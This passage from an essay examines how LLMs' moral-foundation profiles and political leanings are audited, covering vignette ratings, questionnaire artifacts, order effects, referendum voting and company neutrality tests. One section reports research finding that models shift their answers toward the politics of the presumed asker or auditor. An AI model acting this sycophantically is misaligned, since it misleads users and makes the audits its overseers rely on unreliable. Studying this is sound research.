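Suppose a provider's models rate three disloyal acts at 1.4, 2.0 and 1.1, and people rate them at 2.1, 2.2 and 1.7. The differences are −0.7, −0.2 and −0.6. Their mean, Δ, is −0.5, so the models are on average half a point more lenient about disloyalty than people.

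The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The biggest difference was on loyalty violations, which OpenAI's models rated particularly low. Kirgis also mapped the models on the two dimensions along which their ratings varied most. For almost every provider, the larger and more capable models lay farther from the human average than the smaller and earlier ones, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. The models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI lay closer to the human average.

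Kirgis interprets the overall pattern as a liberal slant, which fits the theory, but the vignettes are not well suited to measuring political bias. In the YouGov experiments, ideology made almost no difference to how people weighed the fairness and sanctity vignettes, so judging cheating more harshly than average, or incest more mildly, doesn't make a model's answers liberal. The loyalty result is better evidence of a slant, because ideology did affect how people weighed the loyalty vignettes.

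But the loyalty result may have another explanation. One of the vignettes is about an employee who jokes with competitors about how bad his company's last year was. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. If so, the models may judge disloyal acts leniently because the acts are honest, not because the models give loyalty little weight. Researchers could check by adding disloyal acts that don't involve telling an awkward truth, such as a fan betting against his own team.

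The controls suggest a smaller correction. Most of the models rated these odd but innocent acts at about 0, while people rated them slightly higher. Some people were probably clicking carelessly, which would raise their ratings of mild violations too. If people gave the controls 0.3 on average (an invented figure) and a model gave them 0, a gap of half a point on loyalty might be closer to 0.2. This wouldn't explain why models rate care violations more harshly than people do.

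Kirgis calls his results preliminary. He had few responses and questions and only one human sample, and he couldn't tell whether the pattern came from pre-training or from what companies did afterwards. An appendix also describes the data for the map as 16 sets of responses to 100 questions, which doesn't match the description elsewhere in the paper. The trend with capability is hard to interpret because newer models tend to be larger, more capable and post-trained differently. He ends by asking what moral foundations we want LLMs to have.

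### When GPT-3.5 looked conservative

Early audits had the opposite result. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave about a thousand runs of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a survey based on Graham, Haidt and Nosek's first study, including the question about political identity. The model chose the strongly conservative option in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it chose the strongly liberal one in 99.3% of runs, so it was almost always choosing the last option on the list.

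The label was therefore uninformative, but the foundation ratings changed much less. Under both labels, they were closer to human conservatives' ratings than to human liberals'. Abdulhai and colleagues had found a similar pattern with other GPT-3 models.

The table compares the runs in which GPT-3.5 called itself liberal with people's average scores in the 2011 study of the MFQ. The last column shows the gap between the average for care and fairness and the average for loyalty, authority and sanctity, calculated as the first minus the second. More liberal people tend to have a larger gap.

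| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.02 | 4.33 | 2.10 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 1.40 |
| Liberals | 3.93 | 4.04 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.44 | 2.19 |
| Moderates | 3.68 | 3.77 | 2.56 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| Conservatives | 3.48 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 2.88 | 0.55 |

By this measure, GPT-3.5 is 0.8 points to the right of liberals, level with moderates, and 0.8 points to the left of conservatives. The study's whole sample, which also included libertarians, had an average gap of 1.86 because about two thirds of the 32,263 respondents were liberals. An auditor who used that average as the human baseline would conclude that GPT-3.5 leans right by about half a point, while one who used moderates as the baseline would call the same answers neutral.

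Which political group the runs are closest to also depends on how distance is measured. Park and colleagues found that these runs were closest to conservatives when they added up the absolute differences on the five foundations, but closest to moderates when they used straight-line distance. The straight-line result was narrow, with a distance of 1.499 to moderates and 1.505 to the next closest group.

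GPT-3.5 looked conservative largely because it rated nearly everything as highly relevant. It scored higher on fairness than liberals did and higher on authority than conservatives did. Its average over all five foundations was 3.34, compared with 2.67 for liberals, 2.89 for moderates and 3.13 for conservatives. Because conservatives give the highest ratings overall, a model that rates everything highly will tend to score close to them.

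An instrument that forces choices between foundations avoids this problem. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, to rank the five foundations. All eight put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last. But a ranking must put some foundation last, and it doesn't show how large the gaps are. Neuman and colleagues advise caution about interpreting the rankings politically, because the models defended them with universal principles such as preventing harm, not with arguments for a party. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which scored eight models in political role-plays, found a similar pattern without using the foundations. On scales up to 20, the models averaged 16.96 for egalitarianism, 6.14 for deference to authority and 7.12 for attachment to tradition.

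The GPT-3.5 study and Kirgis's used different models, instruments, prompts and baselines, and any of these differences could have helped to reverse the result. Researchers would have to change one at a time to find out which did. Kirgis's map provides a partial test because it includes GPT-3.5-Turbo, a close relative of the model that Park and colleagues used. GPT-3.5-Turbo lies outside the cluster of OpenAI's later models, even though Kirgis had all of them rate the same vignettes and compared them with the same people. The models themselves therefore seem to have changed, which makes the early result a poor guide to current ones.

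### Do the scores describe anything stable?

An audit of a model's principles is most useful if it predicts how the model will judge actual cases. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answer the MFQ and 68 vignettes in the same conversation, up to 200 times each. MFQ scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation in how harshly people judge each kind of violation. For the models, they explained less than 8%, except for two of Claude's results at about 10%. A model's score on a foundation seldom predicted its ratings of violations of that foundation. Claude's sanctity score predicted its ratings for every kind of violation, which looks more like general harshness than a concern with sanctity.

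Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but a coherent model could also fail their test. Suppose a model gives loyalty exactly the same weight in every run. Its answers to both instruments would still vary a little at random, and the random variation in one wouldn't predict the random variation in the other, so the model would fail. People pass because they differ in how much they value loyalty. A fairer test would compare many different models to see whether those that score high on loyalty in the MFQ also judge disloyal acts more harshly. Without such evidence, an auditor shouldn't assume that a model's MFQ profile predicts its judgments.

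*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, with a method that doesn't treat a model's runs as if they were people. Each model compared pairs of vignettes about different foundations, and the study measured how likely it was to pick each act as worse. If a model judges cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, it must also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty for any ranking of the violations to describe its choices. Each model was given twelve sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two vignette orders.

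In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. The model followed such a ranking with at least 90% probability for each pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping which vignette came first changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok put physical harm at the top of its ranking in one order and second from the bottom in the other.

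Averaging each model's answers hid nearly all of this. Four of the five models then had almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. Most people in an earlier study also ranked those two as worst and mildest. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any of the twelve sets of answers that went into it.

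For example, suppose a model picks cruelty as worse than disloyalty 90% of the time when cruelty comes first, and 30% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, so an auditor would conclude that the model usually rates cruelty as worse, but a user who mentioned the disloyal act first would usually get the opposite answer. Averaging over both orders is still the right way to estimate a model's overall tendency, but the auditor should also report how much the order matters, because a user usually asks a question in only one order. Wasson and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, and order might affect models less when they do reason.

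### Who asks, and what they ask about

Models also adjust their answers to the person who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using political surveys instead of moral foundations. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, by default between 70% and 77% of a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats. When the prompt began with the asker identifying as a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%.

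The models seem to treat the asker as left-leaning by default. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them which answer the asker wanted to hear, without giving any cue about who that was, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time. In a separate test, the models usually guessed that the asker was a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers conclude that standard audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to a presumed auditor.

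The lopsided shifts are weaker evidence for this than they look, since a model that starts at 75% has much more room to fall than to rise. But the size of the fall is a serious problem for any audit that uses a single prompt. An MFQ audit could easily have the same weakness, and a conservative who tells a chatbot about his politics may never get the liberal answers that the audit found.

A model's apparent politics can also change when the questions become more concrete. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left. He then had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, using the government's official summaries. The eight models that gave enough answers to analyze had agreed with the Social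 Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more on the referenda. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

The referenda took place between 2021 and 2026, so the models may have learned some of the results from their training text. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side 47 times out of 48. A model that repeats known results will look centrist if centrist parties usually back the winners. Barmettler's comparison would be more convincing with referenda held after the models' training ended. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to infer from a model's abstract principles how it would handle a particular law.

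### Is distance from the average a bias?

In statistics, a measurement is biased if it systematically misses the true value, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Kirgis's Δ is a bias in this sense only if the models should have given the average American's rating. For moral judgments, this means either that the average American is right or that models should match the average whether or not it is right. The first is implausible as a general rule, since whole societies have been wrong about matters such as caste. The second makes matching a population the goal, which needs its own defense.

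A defender of the audit can argue that a chatbot that gives little weight to loyalty may advise millions of people, all in the same direction, while a person with the same view affects only a few friends. On this view, the average serves as a baseline from which a company shouldn't push the public, whether or not the average is right. This is the best argument for taking foundation audits seriously, because a chatbot could push the public in this way even if no conversation mentioned a political party.

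It has two weaknesses. A model with exactly average scores would also push people, moving both a pacifist and a career soldier toward the middle. A questionnaire also measures only the ratings a model gives when asked, not whether its advice changes anyone's mind. To establish influence, researchers would have to compare people's views before and after they used the model.

Distance from the average doesn't make a model unusual either, because most people are some distance from it. The Norwegian study measured distance in a way that takes account of how much people vary on each foundation and how their scores go together. For a profile **x**, with **μ** the average human profile and Σ the covariance matrix of people's scores, the squared distance is

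*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

With five foundations, the average of *d*² across the people in the sample is almost exactly 5, whatever their scores are. Google's Gemma 4 had a *d*² of 3.65, so it was closer to the center than the Norwegians were on average, even though it scored about six points above their average on both care and fairness, which looks like a large bias on scales that span 30 points. Qwen3-14B, at 6.26, was only slightly farther out than the Norwegians were on average. The six-point difference is the relevant measure for someone worried about a model's influence, while *d*² helps show whether its values are strange.

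A political bias also has to favor a side. A judge may care little about loyalty and still give a patriotic group and its opponents an equally fair hearing. Another judge may have average values but keep interrupting one side's lawyer. The first judge would fail a foundation audit, and the second would pass.

### How companies and the US government define neutrality

AI companies worry more about the second kind of judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of biased behavior: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing political questions without a good reason. The company created about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had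 a version of GPT-5 grade the answers. Bias was low on neutral prompts and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic tests this with pairs of prompts from opposite sides. A model does badly if it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

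These tests also involve judgment, since the companies wrote the standards and models do the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded some of the answers that Claude had graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one of the answers sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition. Another option is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers that more users trusted. Users' perceptions are a sensible measure of trust, but users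 can also see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

Anthropic published its method while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order defines a neutral model as a nonpartisan tool that doesn't skew its answers toward ideological dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

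A foundation audit can't prove that a company has broken this rule, because the rule depends partly on the developer's intent. Low loyalty scores could come from a deliberate choice, from training for honesty, or from the text a model learned from. The order also gives an example of a dogma from only one side of American politics, so it offers less guidance on how to recognize a slant toward the other.

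OpenAI's definition conflicts with foundation audits more directly. To answer the MFQ, a model has to state moral views as its own, and some of the items are political. A model that answers the item about pride in the country's history with a 0 or a 5 comes close to what OpenAI counts as bias. A model that says it has no country and explains why people disagree would do well on OpenAI's test, but the auditor couldn't score its answer.

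Still, a foundation audit may detect bias that tests built around political topics miss. The woman whose brother stole money isn't asking about politics. If a chatbot routinely tells people like her to report their relatives, and treats family loyalty as an excuse, it could pass every test with paired political prompts and still favor one moral outlook in thousands of private decisions. OpenAI's prompts include cultural questions, but its examples cover topics that already divide the parties, such as whether women should have children young. A more direct test would present the woman's dilemma many times, with some users saying that family comes first and others that nobody is above the law. Raters who hold each view could then judge whether the chatbot had taken it seriously.
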